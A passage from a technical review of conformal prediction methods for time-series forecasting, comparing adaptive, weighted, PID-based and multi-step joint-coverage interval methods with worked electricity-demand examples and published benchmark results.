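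Gibbs and Candès prove a bound on the squared difference between the current miss rate and the target. The step size that minimises this bound is proportional to the square root of how far the ideal level moves between forecasts. Nobody observes that movement, so the result supports the intuition that faster change needs larger steps but doesn't show what step size to use. In their stock-market test, a step size of γ = 0.005 was enough. For the four stocks on which a fixed level failed, ACI's coverage over moving two-year windows stayed within the range expected if hits and misses were independent.

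### The long-run bound and what it permits

ACI's guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T forecasts,

αₜ₌ᴛ₊₁ = α₁ + γ × (αT − number of misses),

and dividing by γT gives

miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ₌ᴛ₊₁)/(γT).

The level can never stray far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the interval is infinite, so the next result is a hit and the level rises. Above 1 the interval is empty, so the next result is a miss and the level falls. Since no step is larger than γ, the level always lies between −γ and 1 + γ. The miss rate therefore differs from α by at most

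(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT).

This guarantee holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, without assumptions about dependence, stationarity or the quality of the network. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) nevertheless calls it weaker than the usual conformal guarantee, because it concerns only the average over the data stream.

With α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and a year of daily forecasts, the bound is 50 percentage points. It is this large mostly because it also covers the case of too few misses. Since the final level is at least −γ, the miss rate can exceed α by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT), or 5.8 points, so coverage over the year is at least 84.2%. Increasing γ to 0.05 raises this minimum to 89.2%.

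The bound becomes tighter as γ grows, so choosing γ by the bound alone would lead to absurdly large steps. With γ = 10, for example, a hit raises the level by 1 and a miss lowers it by 9. Starting from 0.1, the operator gets one ordinary 90% interval. If it hits, the level becomes 1.1 and the next interval is empty. An empty interval always misses, so the level falls to −7.9, and eight infinite intervals follow before it returns to 0.1. If the ordinary interval misses, nine infinite intervals follow. Either way, every ten evenings contain exactly one miss, so coverage is exactly 90%, but the band is worthless because only one of the ten intervals is usable.

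### Running several step sizes at once

*Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2022) examines the width of ACI's intervals, which the long-run bound does not address. When scores are exchangeable, adaptation brings no benefit, and the changing level usually makes intervals wider on average. For normal errors and nominal 99% intervals, the average width increases by 1.6% with γ = 0.03 and 3.4% with γ = 0.05.

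Strong autocorrelation reverses the result. In one simulated series, each error was 0.99 times the previous one plus fresh noise. The 90% intervals calibrated on a moving window at a fixed level contained only 72.6% of outcomes. ACI intervals contained 90% with γ = 0.01 and 92% with γ = 0.05. As autocorrelation increased, the step size γ that gave the narrowest intervals first rose and then fell, because a stable level works better when errors are very persistent. A user can't easily work out the right γ from the data.

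Zaffran and colleagues propose AgACI, which runs ACI with many step sizes γ (30 in one experiment) and averages the resulting intervals. It weights the lower and upper ends separately, based on each version's past pinball loss, the loss used to train quantile networks. Before averaging, it replaces infinite ends with large finite values. AgACI's coverage was at least 89.8% in the main simulations, but there is no proof that averaging preserves ACI's long-run guarantee. The simpler rule of choosing the γ that has performed best so far covered too few outcomes in their simulations, because a setting that has just produced narrow intervals without missing is slightly more likely to miss next.

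Another test used French electricity prices from 2019, with a separate random forest for each hour. ACI with γ = 0.01 or 0.05 gave the narrowest intervals with adequate coverage. AgACI's intervals were somewhat wider and covered slightly too often, but AgACI doesn't require choosing γ. DtACI, from *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), also runs ACI with several step sizes, but it weights their levels αₜ instead of the endpoints of their intervals.

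### Adjusting the width directly with PID control

ACI produces infinite intervals because it adjusts the level, and near zero the width depends very nonlinearly on the level. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) adjusts the width directly. Its method resembles a PID controller, a standard engineering device that corrects a quantity using its latest error, its accumulated error and a prediction of where it is heading.

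The first part, called quantile tracking, updates the half-width q by

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(missₜ − α).

The step size η is in megawatts and is typically a tenth of the largest recent score. If that score is 1,460 MW, η is 146 MW, so a miss adds 131 MW to the half-width and a hit removes 15 MW. The interval stays finite after any finite run of misses. If the scores are bounded by b, the long-run miss rate differs from α by at most (b + η)/(ηT), and the method doesn't require knowing b.

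The second part adds a correction based on the number of misses so far minus the number expected. If 100 forecasts produce 15 misses when 10 were expected, the difference is 5. The correction is small when this difference is small and grows steeply when the difference is large. This ensures long-run coverage even for unbounded scores, but only because the correction can become infinite in extreme cases.

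The third part is a scorecaster, a second model that forecasts the next score. It is the only part that adjusts the band before a miss. In the demand example, a scorecaster with a daily cycle could widen the band at 5 p.m. and narrow it at night. Long-run coverage holds whatever the scorecaster predicts, because the correction from the running total makes up for the scorecaster's mistakes.

Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the full method to four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, starting from the ensemble forecast used by the US public health agency. Over ten weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave, the ensemble's 80% intervals contained the outcome twice, and the corrected intervals contained it seven times. The ensemble made little use of connections between states, whereas the scorecaster learned from forecast errors in all fifty. In a test on half-hourly electricity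 demand in New South Wales, a Transformer network forecast a whole day at a time, and the scorecaster captured the daily pattern in its errors. They caution that such large gains require predictable forecast errors. When nothing predictable remains, a scorecaster only adds noise and makes the intervals less stable, as happened in some of their stock-market tests.

### Correcting a forecaster that is always too low

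ACI and simple quantile tracking keep the interval centred on the forecast, which makes it wider than necessary when the forecaster is biased. After the data centres arrive, a symmetric 90% interval needs a half-width of about 825 MW. Moving the centre up by 440 MW would reduce this to 493 MW. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lade, Krishna J. and Kumar, April 2026) adds this step to ACI in a method called BC-ACI.

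BC-ACI estimates the forecaster's bias with a running average of the signed errors, giving the newest error a weight of 5% and the previous average 95%. Only if this estimate exceeds half the median absolute deviation of the recent errors, a measure of their typical spread, does BC-ACI shift the centre by the estimated bias and recalculate the past scores around the new centre. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 300 MW, the threshold is about 101 MW. With a true bias of 440 MW, the estimate on average passes this threshold after six observations and reaches 90% of the bias after 45. The long-run bound still applies, because its derivation uses only the hits, the misses and the extreme intervals.

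Lade and colleagues tested BC-ACI on simulated series whose level, volatility or both changed halfway. BC-ACI helped most with ridge regression, a form of linear regression, trained once before a change in both level and volatility. The Winkler score (lower is better) fell 32%, from 10.57 to 7.17. Under the same change, a forecaster that repeats the last value scored 9.55 without BC-ACI's correction and 9.60 with it, because this forecaster adjusts to a new level by itself. With no change in level or volatility, average scores were nearly identical (5.08 and 5.09).

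The correction made the score 6% to 15% worse on three real datasets (household electricity, transformer oil temperature and weather). Lade and colleagues call this neutral because the differences were not statistically significant. However, they did only eight runs per dataset and used a one-sided test for improvement, which cannot detect harm. The real series had no clear shift, so the results do not rule out a benefit when a shift occurs. They expect neural networks deployed without retraining to benefit as well, but did not test any.

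### Combining PID controllers

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* that PID controller settings with nearly the same coverage can produce intervals of different widths. Their method, PID-Expert, runs 343 controllers in parallel on the same forecasts and averages their half-widths.

After each outcome, each controller's loss is its interval width divided by a typical width, plus a penalty λ if the interval missed the outcome. Controllers with low losses gain weight. The method then spreads a small share of the total weight evenly over all controllers, so that one that has performed badly can regain weight. The penalty λ rises when the combined interval misses the outcome and falls when it covers it. This adjustment is necessary because the coverage of an averaged interval is not the average of the separate coverages.

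In a simulation with a neural forecaster, each of the 343 controllers produced bands that covered between 90.1% and 90.9% of outcomes. The mean band width was 0.360 with the standard PID setting and 0.352 with PID-Expert. The controller with the narrowest bands had a width of 0.348, but the user could identify it only afterwards.

The next table gives results at 90% nominal coverage for a neural forecaster on two real series: hourly bicycle rentals in Washington and industrial electricity demand in Ordos, China. The scaled score is the average Winkler score divided by the error of a naive forecast.

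| Method | Rentals: coverage | Width | Scaled score | Demand: coverage | Width | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DtACI | 89.4% | 334.0 | 2.84 | 89.9% | 83.4 | 3.23 |
| AgACI | 90.3% | 349.1 | 2.81 | 89.9% | 83.8 | 3.23 |
| Conformal PID | 89.9% | 355.0 | 2.89 | 89.9% | 85.5 | 3.29 |
| PID-Expert | 90.0% | 332.2 | 2.84 | 89.9% | 83.6 | 3.23 |

PID-Expert's intervals were 6.4% narrower than the single controller's on rentals and 2.2% narrower on demand. Across all forecasters tested, the reduction ranged from 1.7% to 6.6%. But DtACI, which only adjusts levels, did about as well on both series. PID-Expert had a clearer advantage over DtACI in simulations whose mean drifted gradually. Its intervals there had an average width of 4.98, against 5.80 for DtACI, although its coverage was slightly lower (89.7% against 90.6%).

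The guarantee is weaker than the one for a single controller. The miss rate exceeds α by at most λ/(νT), where λ is the final penalty and ν is the step by which it changes. To show that this excess goes to zero, Liu and colleagues have to assume that a high penalty brings the combined interval's miss rate below α.

### Weighting past errors

All these rules except the scorecaster respond only after errors occur. If a single ACI level covers all hours, evening misses widen the night intervals, when errors are small again. A separate level for each hour avoids this, but the operator has to think of each such pattern beforehand. Weighted conformal prediction is more general because it can give any past error more or less influence on the next interval.

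Each past score Sᵢ receives a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. Tonight's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite and gives it weight 1. The half-width q̂ is the smallest value for which the scores less than or equal to q̂ have at least a fraction 1 − α of the total weight. If all weights equal 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Suppose that, of the 19 evening errors in the earlier example, where the half-width was 1,210 MW, the three largest (1,080, 1,210 and 1,460 MW) came from a distant cold spell, and the operator's rule gives errors of that age a weight of 0.25. The total weight is 16 + 0.75 + 1 = 17.75, where the final 1 is for the new forecast's error, and 90% of that is 15.975. The 16 smallest errors have a combined weight of 16, which just exceeds 15.975, so the half-width falls to the largest of them, 930 MW. The operator must set the age-based rule in advance,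 since reducing the weights because those errors were large would invalidate the guarantee.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* gives a bound on the coverage that this procedure can lose:

loss ≤ Σ wᵢ dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole series and its distribution after swapping observation i with the new observation. In an exchangeable series every dᵢ is zero, so the weights do not reduce coverage. If the observations are independent, dᵢ is at most 2D − D², where D is the distance between the distribution of observation i and that of the new one. The bound also holds with residuals in place of the observations, which usually makes the distances smaller.

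NexCP, the version for time series, uses weights that decline with age, such as wᵢ = ρⁿ⁺¹⁻ⁱ for some ρ below 1. Suppose the operator has 365 independent daily errors and the data centres arrived 100 days ago. The distance between the old and new error distributions is D = 0.54, so dᵢ is at most 0.79 for the 265 older errors and zero for the rest. With equal weights, the bound allows a loss of 57 percentage points. With ρ = 0.97, the older errors have less than 5% of the total weight and the loss is at most 3.6 points. Ignoring sampling error, actual coverage would be about 73% with equal weights and 92% with NexCP. (It exceeds 90% because the infinite score has 3% of the weight.)

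Faster decay reduces the influence of old errors sooner, but it also lowers the total weight. A finite 90% interval requires the weights of the past errors to add up to at least 9. With ρ = 0.9, they add up to less than 9 however long the record is, so every interval is infinite.

Recency weights also can't correct for autocorrelation. If errors are strongly correlated from one hour to the next, swapping the latest error with one from last month creates a visible jump in the series. The distances dᵢ are then large for most observations, whatever weights the operator chooses. NexCP can handle gradual or sudden change. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% coverage for a long stretch, while the weighted intervals stayed close to the target.

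### Predicting the next residual's quantiles

When a forecaster's errors are autocorrelated, recent errors help predict the next one. SPCI, the method in Xu and Xie (2023), *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series*, uses a second model to predict the quantiles of the next residual from the most recent ones, then adds those quantiles to the point forecast. Xu and Xie's earlier method, EnbPI, instead uses the empirical quantiles of a sliding window of residuals.

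Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 300 MW and each is 0.6 times the previous one plus independent normal noise. After an error of +600 MW, the next error is centred on +360 MW, with a standard deviation of 240 MW. The correct 90% interval runs from 35 MW below the forecast to 755 MW above it. The ordinary interval of ±493 MW would be 25% wider but would contain the outcome only 71% of the time (see the previous section).

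SPCI trains a random forest to predict quantiles, so it does not assume this linear pattern. It refits the forest at every step, which takes a lot of compute on long series. It also splits the 10% of misses between the two ends to make the interval as narrow as possible. A random forest's quantile is a weighted quantile of the residuals it was trained on, so Xu and Xie describe SPCI as a version of NexCP that learns its weights from the data. They prove that coverage given the inputs approaches the target as the quantile estimates become accurate.

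*Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (2024) defines the ideal weight of a residual as the probability that it comes last, given the values of all n + 1 residuals, including tonight's, but not their order. If the residuals are exchangeable, each weight is 1/(n + 1), which gives the ordinary conformal interval. If they are autocorrelated and the recent ones are high, high values are more likely to come last. The paper estimates the ideal weights with a kernel that gives more weight to past residuals from situations similar to the present one. The loss of coverage depends on how far the estimated weights are from the ideal ones.

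### Learning which past situations are similar

*Conformal Prediction for Time Series with Modern Hopfield Networks* (Auer, Gauch and colleagues, 2023) introduced HopCPT, which uses a neural network to find past situations that resemble the present one. A Hopfield network stores patterns and retrieves those most similar to a query. The modern version works much like the attention mechanism in a Transformer.

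1. A small network converts the inputs at each past time, such as weather and recent demand, into a vector. It adds the position in time, so that the method can learn to prefer recent errors if that helps.
2. HopCPT compares tonight's vector with each past one and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1.
3. It draws past signed errors at random, with probabilities equal to the weights.
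4. It adds the 5% and 95% quantiles of the drawn errors to the forecast.

Auer and colleagues train the weights on part of the calibration data by predicting each absolute error as a weighted average of the others. The network therefore learns to treat two situations as similar if the forecaster tends to make errors of the same size in both.

Their simulated example shows why this can work better than relying on recent errors. The series alternates between two regimes, each lasting 1 to 25 steps, and the outcome in both is 10 + x plus noise. In the calm regime, x is 3 and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1.5 (taking their x/2 as the standard deviation). In the noisy regime, x is 21 and the noise is uniform between −21 and 21.

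If the forecaster has learned 10 + x, the ideal 90% interval has a half-width of 2.5 in the calm regime and 18.9 in the noisy one. An interval based on all past errors uses one half-width for both. If the regimes are equally common, that half-width is 16.8, which covers every outcome in the calm regime and 80% in the noisy one. The interval's width is 33.6, compared with a mean of 21.4 for the ideal intervals. A band that uses only the most recent errors does worst just after a switch. If it still has the calm half-width of 2.5 when the noisy regime begins, it covers about 12% of outcomes.

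HopCPT can retrieve errors from earlier noisy periods as soon as x jumps to 21. In Auer and colleagues' test, it kept its coverage and had the narrowest intervals. EnbPI lost coverage after switches to the noisy regime, while SPCI, NexCP and split conformal prediction kept theirs but had wide intervals throughout. The example favours HopCPT because x reveals the regime exactly. Calibrating separately for each value of x would also work here, but learned similarity is useful when the operator does not know which inputs matter.

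Auer and colleagues then compared the methods on real data in 2023. The table shows their results for an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, with nominal 90% intervals.

| Method | Solar: coverage | Width | Sap flow: coverage | Width | River flow: coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopCPT | 90.1% | 17.9 | 90.4% | 594 | 90.1% | 1.39 |
| SPCI | 91.4% | 27.8 | 90.4% | 628 | 92.7% | 1.58 |
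| NexCP | 89.9% | 28.2 | 90.0% | 990 | 90.0% | 1.94 |
| EnbPI's sliding window | 88.2% | 24.6 | 88.1% | 768 | 84.6% | 1.55 |
| Split conformal | 90.7% | 33.0 | 85.8% | 817 | 90.9% | 2.08 |

HopCPT had the narrowest intervals on all three. The gain was largest for solar radiation, where night, clear days and cloudy days produce very different errors. For air quality with the same type of network, learned similarity did not narrow the intervals. HopCPT's river-flow coverage also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

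Auer and colleagues compared HopCPT with EnbPI without its bootstrap ensemble and with a version of SPCI modified to handle the larger datasets. They compared ACI only on forecasts from LightGBM, the decision-tree method, because they ran ACI on top of predicted quantiles. On the solar data, ACI and HopCPT both had 90.1% coverage, but ACI's mean interval width was 67.1 and HopCPT's was 37.7. The two can be combined, since ACI can adjust the level of any of these intervals.

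Recency weights helped most on the sap-flow data with a linear forecaster, whose errors had a trend. Split conformal intervals covered only 54% of outcomes there, while NexCP's covered 88.5%.

The bound on lost coverage requires weights fixed in advance, so it does not directly apply to HopCPT, whose weights depend on the data. HopCPT's own guarantee holds only in the limit, and only if the network correctly identifies situations with the same error distribution. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution.

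### Comparing situations inside the forecaster

*Attention-Based Feature Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, November 2025) combines similarity weights with ACI's adjustment of the level. Its method, AFOCP, divides the forecaster's network into a first part that turns the inputs into a vector of features and a second part that turns the features into a forecast. It then gives more weight to past situations whose features are similar to the current ones.

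The nonconformity score is also a distance in feature space. For each past outcome, AFOCP searches for features that the second part of the network would have turned into that outcome, and the score is the distance from the actual features to the closest such features. AFOCP takes the weighted quantile of these distances and computes which forecasts the second part could produce from features within that distance. This calculation may overstate the range but never understates it. As with BC-ACI, the long-run bound still holds because ACI sets the level.

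Zhu and colleagues report intervals up to 88% narrower than those of ordinary ACI, with coverage close to the target on one simulated and four real datasets. The simulated data are a 50-dimensional version of HopCPT's two regimes, with segments of 40 to 80 steps. The intervals narrowed as the memory grew to about 80 steps, long enough to contain a full segment. Both changes helped in their tests, and the weights helped most on the simulated data. Using more features widened the feature-based intervals, probably because the extra features carried irrelevant variation.

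The tests were small, with at most 2,000 observations per series, 15% of them used for testing. They compared AFOCP only with ACI and partial versions of AFOCP, so they do not show whether it improves on HopCPT or SPCI. A proof that feature-based intervals are narrower on average assumes, among other things, that converting feature distances back into forecasts does not make the typical interval much longer. Whether this holds depends on the network and the data.

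### How bootstrap width depends on the present state

Bootstrap intervals adapt to recent data because every simulated future starts from the latest observed values. But if the simulation draws from a single pool of residuals, only the centre of the one-step-ahead interval moves. Its width stays constant because the noise added to f̂(history) has the same distribution for every history.

From the second step on, the width can depend on the current value of the series, because the model transforms the noise from the first step. In Wu's series, the next value is log(Y² + 1) plus standard normal noise, so the standard deviation one step ahead is 1 from every starting point. Two steps ahead, it is 1.13 from a starting value of 0 and 1.25 from a starting value of 2. Simulated paths that start at 0 are centred on 0 after one step, where the curve is flat and passes on little of the noise. Paths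 that start at 2 are centred on 1.6, where the slope is 0.9 and more of the noise carries through. In a linear autoregression the slope is the same everywhere, so the width at a given horizon is the same from every starting point. At long horizons, the effect of the starting point fades.

The demand network outputs all 24 hours at once, so simulated noise never passes through it. Adding past errors to the forecast at each horizon separately gives bands whose width depends on the horizon but not on today's conditions.

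Refitting makes even the one-step width vary, but only through estimation error. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 300 MW, and the standard deviation of the retrained networks' forecasts is 50 MW on an ordinary evening and 300 MW on the hottest evening in a decade. If the noise and the forecasts are normally distributed, the 90% half-width is 500 MW on the ordinary evening and 698 MW on the hot one. The extra width reflects a lack of training data for such heat. It does not account for demand itself becoming more erratic, because the simulated noise is the same on both evenings.

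To capture that, the operator needs a model of the noise, such as the GARCH model that Dadhe and Engell combined with a neural network. For example, take

next variance = 9,000 + 0.2 × (last error)² + 0.7 × (last variance),

which gives a long-run standard deviation of 300 MW. After an error of 900 MW in otherwise normal conditions, the standard deviation for the next hour rises to 484 MW and the 90% half-width from 493 to 796 MW. After an error of zero, the half-width falls to 441 MW. The bootstrap divides each past residual by its estimated standard deviation, draws from the results, and multiplies each draw by the current one. Over several steps, each simulated error also changes the variance of the next, so some simulated paths become turbulent and others stay calm.

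The variance model barely changed coverage in Dadhe and Engell's experiments, but overall coverage says little about whether the width follows the noise.

GARCH responds to recent errors, but it misses a pattern like the evening one unless the operator adds the hour as an input. Grouping residuals by forecast level is simpler. The operator might keep one pool for forecasts below 18,000 MW and another for those above. In a multi-step simulation, each step draws a residual from the pool that matches its simulated forecast, so paths that reach high demand receive larger noise.

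Local resampling uses weights instead of fixed groups, so it draws residuals more often from situations similar to the present one. HopCPT does this in its third step. For one-step-ahead forecasts, a local residual bootstrap without refitting is therefore almost the same as HopCPT, except that HopCPT takes its errors from data outside the training set, so they are not artificially small. The bootstrap can also draw again at each later step of a simulated path.

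All these refinements reduce the number of residuals used to compute each interval. The standard error of each end of a 90% interval is about 11% of the residuals' standard deviation with 365 independent normal residuals, and about 30% with 50. Wu's theorem also does not cover these refinements, because it assumes that the noise has the same distribution whatever the history. The model-free bootstrap drops this assumption but becomes difficult to use when there are many lags.

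None of these bootstraps adjusts when its intervals miss, so after a structural break each continues to draw from the old residuals until the operator retrains the network or updates the pool. ACI can add this feedback by choosing which quantiles of the simulated errors to use. Its long-run bound still holds as long as the interval becomes infinite when the level is below zero and empty when it is above one. In the data-centre example, however, the level must fall to about 0.006. With 1,000 simulated errors, each end of the interval would then depend on the three most extreme errors on that side.

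## Bands that cover a whole multi-step forecast

### Why pointwise intervals miss most paths

The bands so far are pointwise. An operator who schedules generation for a whole day may need a simultaneous band, because 24 pointwise 90% intervals would contain the whole path on only about 8% of days if misses were independent.

Positive dependence raises this figure. If demand is above the interval at 5 p.m., it will probably be above it at 6 p.m. too, so misses cluster on the same days. Suppose the day consists of four independent six-hour blocks, and the hours within a block always miss together. The whole path then stays inside on 0.9⁴, or 66%, of days. There are still 2.4 misses a day on average, so the other 34% of days average about seven misses. In general, Wolf and Wunderli (2015) explain in *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions* that the probability of covering the path lies between max(0,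 1 − Hα) and 1 − α. For the operator, the range is 0 to 90%, and the probability reaches 90% only if all 24 hours miss together.

A simultaneous band therefore needs a lower miss rate at each hour. Breitung (2012), in *Bootstrapping joint prediction regions*, notes that this rate, if the same at every horizon, must lie between α/H and α. The table shows the rate that gives 90% joint coverage in the demand example, and the half-width at 6 p.m. for normal errors with a standard deviation of 741 MW.

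| Dependence between hours | Miss rate per hour | Half-width at 6 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| All hours miss together | 10% | 1,219 MW |
| Four independent blocks | 2.6% | 1,650 MW |
| Independent hours | 0.44% | 2,111 MW |
| Unknown (α/H) | 0.42% | 2,123 MW |

Dividing α by H makes the band almost no wider than necessary if the hours are independent. With the four blocks, the band is 29% wider than necessary and its joint coverage is 98%.

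### Dividing the miss rate across horizons

*Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* (Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2021) applies the α/H rule to recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time and carry a summary forward. The method needs many series, such as one for each patient in a hospital, and treats each whole series as a single observation. Values within a series can depend on each other in any way, as long as the series are exchangeable.

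1. Train the network on some of the series and keep m others for calibration.
2. Forecast the next H values of each calibration series and record the absolute residual at every horizon.
3. At each horizon, use the ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α/H)⌉th smallest residual as the half-width.

Each horizon's interval misses the true value with probability at most α/H, by the usual conformal rank argument. The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of these H probabilities, and so at most α. This last step, the Bonferroni correction, holds whatever the dependence between horizons.

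Because the miss rate is small, the method needs many calibration series. With α = 0.1 and H = 24, the rank in step 3 is at most m only if m ≥ 239. With 239 calibration series, the half-width at each hour is the largest of the 239 errors, and with fewer it is infinite. A single 90% interval needs only nine calibration series to have a finite width.

The operator has only one series, not the 239 needed. Splitting it into days would provide enough examples in about eight months, but the guarantee would become approximate because neighbouring days are dependent.

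In simulations with five-step forecasts and 1,000 calibration series, the method covered between 90.6% and 94.6% of paths. A jackknife method covered at least 97%, but its intervals were wider in nine of the ten settings. Networks trained to output quantiles covered 57–67%. Correct pointwise 90% intervals would cover about 0.9⁵, or 59%, of paths, so the low coverage does not mean that the networks' individual intervals were wrong.

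### Measuring the dependence with a copula

*Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Sun and Yu, 2022) narrows the band by estimating how errors at different horizons depend on each other. It represents this dependence with a copula, which is the joint distribution of several quantities after each is converted to its percentile. The method, CopulaCPTS, splits the calibration series into two sets.

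1. Use the first set to estimate the distribution of errors at each horizon, which turns any error into a percentile.
2. Convert the H errors of each series in the second set into H percentiles.
3. Search for one cut-off per horizon, with the smallest possible sum, such that at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of the n series in the second set stay below all their cut-offs.
4. Convert the cut-offs back into half-widths.

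In the four-block example, the cut-offs would be near the 97.4th percentile instead of the 99.6th.

For forecasts of COVID-19 cases in UK regions, replacing the α/H rule with a copula reduced the band's mean size from 610 to 409 and its joint coverage from 95.4% to 90.5%. For three-second forecasts of vehicle paths, mean size fell from 397 to 127 and joint coverage from 98.8% to 90.2%. In a simulation of moving particles, the reduction in size grew from 30% at 20 steps to over 50% at 25.

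Meeting the condition in step 3 does not in general guarantee joint coverage of 1 − α in finite samples, although Sun and Yu state that it does. The rank argument works for one number per series, but the method fits H cut-offs to the same data. Suppose the second set has nine series, α = 0.1 and H = 24. All nine series must stay below the cut-offs, so the tightest cut-offs are the largest of the nine percentiles at each horizon. A new series exceeds the largest of nine with probability 10% at each horizon. If the horizons are independent, it stays below all 24 cut-offs with probability 0.9²⁴, which is again 8%.

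The problem shrinks as the second set grows. In Sun and Yu's simulations, that set had more than 1,000 series, and coverage was close to the target. The COVID-19 data had only 100 calibration series for both sets combined, and coverage fell below 90% in one of three trials.

### Scoring a path by its largest error

Giving each path a single score avoids this problem. English, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2024), in *JANET*, divide the error at each horizon by a typical error σ̂ₕ for that horizon and take the largest result:

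S = max over h of |yₕ − ŷₕ| / σ̂ₕ.

The ordinary conformal rule computes a threshold q̂ from the calibration scores, and the band at horizon h is ŷₕ ± q̂σ̂ₕ. The whole path stays inside the band exactly when S ≤ q̂, so the rank proof guarantees joint coverage of at least 1 − α for exchangeable series. The scores already account for any dependence between horizons. A finite 90% band needs nine calibration series instead of 239.

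Suppose σ̂ is 215 MW at 3 a.m. and 741 MW at 6 p.m., and one day's forecast is off by 430 MW and 1,300 MW at those hours. Divided by σ̂, the errors are 2.0 and 1.75, so the day's score is 2.0 if no other hour has a higher ratio. If the threshold over all calibration days is 2.4, the band extends 516 MW on either side of the forecast at 3 a.m. and 1,778 MW at 6 p.m.

JANET can use one σ̂ for each horizon or train a second model that predicts σ̂ from the recent history. It can also take the Kth largest scaled error instead of the largest, which allows up to K − 1 misses per path. With H = 24 and K = 3, a path with two misses still counts as covered. The table gives English and colleagues' results for ten-day forecasts of COVID-19 cases with a recurrent network and a 90% target.

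| Method | Joint coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| α/H rule | 92.5% | 921 |
| CopulaCPTS | 85.0% | 655 |
| JANET | 88.8% | 682 |
| JANET, two misses allowed | 91.3% | 468 |

Sun and Yu's split of the same data leaves 80 regions for testing. With a test set of that size, each coverage figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the first and third rows are both compatible with 90% coverage. Allowing two misses in ten days made the band 31% narrower. JANET covered only 85.8% of paths in one particle simulation. If the test set had 500 series, as in Sun and Yu's setup, a shortfall this large would rarely occur by chance.

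For a single series, JANET gets its scores by rotating blocks of the calibration data, as Chernozhukov and colleagues do. The guarantee is then approximate and has the same loose bound.

### Overlapping errors and late feedback

A single series raises two further difficulties if the operator updates the 24-hour forecast every hour, because the outcome of a 24-hour-ahead forecast is known only a day after the operator issues it. First, if new data centres cause a miss at noon, the operator has already issued the next 23 intervals for that horizon at the old width. Second, an adaptive method keeps widening the band for a full day before the first widened interval has an outcome, so it can easily overshoot.

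Successive errors also overlap. In one of the test series in Wang and Hyndman (2024), *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, each value is 0.8 times the previous value, minus 0.5 times the one before, plus noise ε. The two-step error of a perfect model is

εₜ₊₂ + 0.8εₜ₊₁

for a forecast made at time t, and εₜ₊₃ + 0.8εₜ₊₂ for a forecast made one step later. Both contain εₜ₊₂, so their correlation is 0.8/1.64, or 0.49. In general, the h-step errors of an ideal forecaster are correlated with each other up to h − 1 steps apart, a pattern that statisticians call a moving average of order h − 1, or MA(h − 1). Errors at different horizons from the same starting time are related too. Here the two-step error is 0.8 times the one-step error plus new noise. Wang and Hyndman show that such relations are exact if each value depends linearly on earlier ones, and they bound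 the discrepancy for smooth nonlinear rules.

The AcMCP method runs a separate conformal PID controller for each horizon and each end of the interval, using the latest outcomes available. It then shifts the interval by a forecast of the next h-step error. This forecast is the average of two predictions, one from an MA(h − 1) model of past h-step errors and the other from a regression of the h-step error on the shorter-horizon errors from the same starting time. The regression uses predictions in place of errors that are not yet known.

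This shift may use less of the dependence between errors than its design suggests. The latest known h-step error is h steps older than the one to predict, and an MA(h − 1) model includes correlation only up to lag h − 1, so its forecast is just its estimated mean. The regression takes similar forecasts as inputs, so it also returns roughly the mean. AcMCP therefore seems to shift the interval by about the average past error at that horizon, much as bias-corrected adaptive conformal inference does. In Wang and Hyndman's linear simulation, where a well-fitted model has almost no bias, the intervals with and without the shift mostly coincided.

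The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of these predictions. After n forecasts at horizon h, the miss rate at each end differs from its target by at most

(c·g(n) + h)/n,

where c·g(n) is the number of excess misses at which the controller forces the interval to cover. The h in the numerator is the price of late feedback. For a year of hourly forecasts at horizon 24, it adds only 0.27 percentage points.

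This is long-run coverage for each horizon, not for the whole path. The operator could get long-run joint coverage by running every horizon at α/H, because the share of paths with at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the horizons' miss rates. But each end of each interval would miss only once in 480 forecasts, so the controllers would have very few misses to adjust to.

On daily electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, AcMCP's intervals were 19% narrower three days ahead and 22% narrower seven days ahead than intervals from the same controllers with a generic error forecast. The point forecasts came from a regression on temperature. In a simulation with a small neural network, AcMCP's intervals were narrower than the generic version's two steps ahead but wider three steps ahead. Both methods kept coverage over short windows closer to 90% than split conformal prediction did, but their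 intervals were wider and more variable.

### What the conformalForecast package implements

*conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, October 2026) presents an R package with five methods for multi-step forecasts: split conformal prediction, its weighted version, ACI, conformal PID and AcMCP. The package accepts point forecasts from any source. It stores errors separately for each horizon and calibrates only on errors already observed. PID and AcMCP have a long-run guarantee at each horizon, but no one has established one for the multi-step version of ACI. None of the five methods gives simultaneous coverage of the whole path.

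Wang and Girolimetto applied the package to the market operator's electricity price forecasts for New South Wales in April 2026. The table shows results for nominal 90% intervals, with widths and Winkler scores in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour.

| Method | 15 minutes: coverage | Width | Winkler | 60 minutes: coverage | Width | Winkler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90.5% | 38.4 | 58.1 | 90.7% | 67.8 | 118.2 |
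| Conformal PID | 89.5% | 26.2 | 44.8 | 88.6% | 81.2 | 147.3 |
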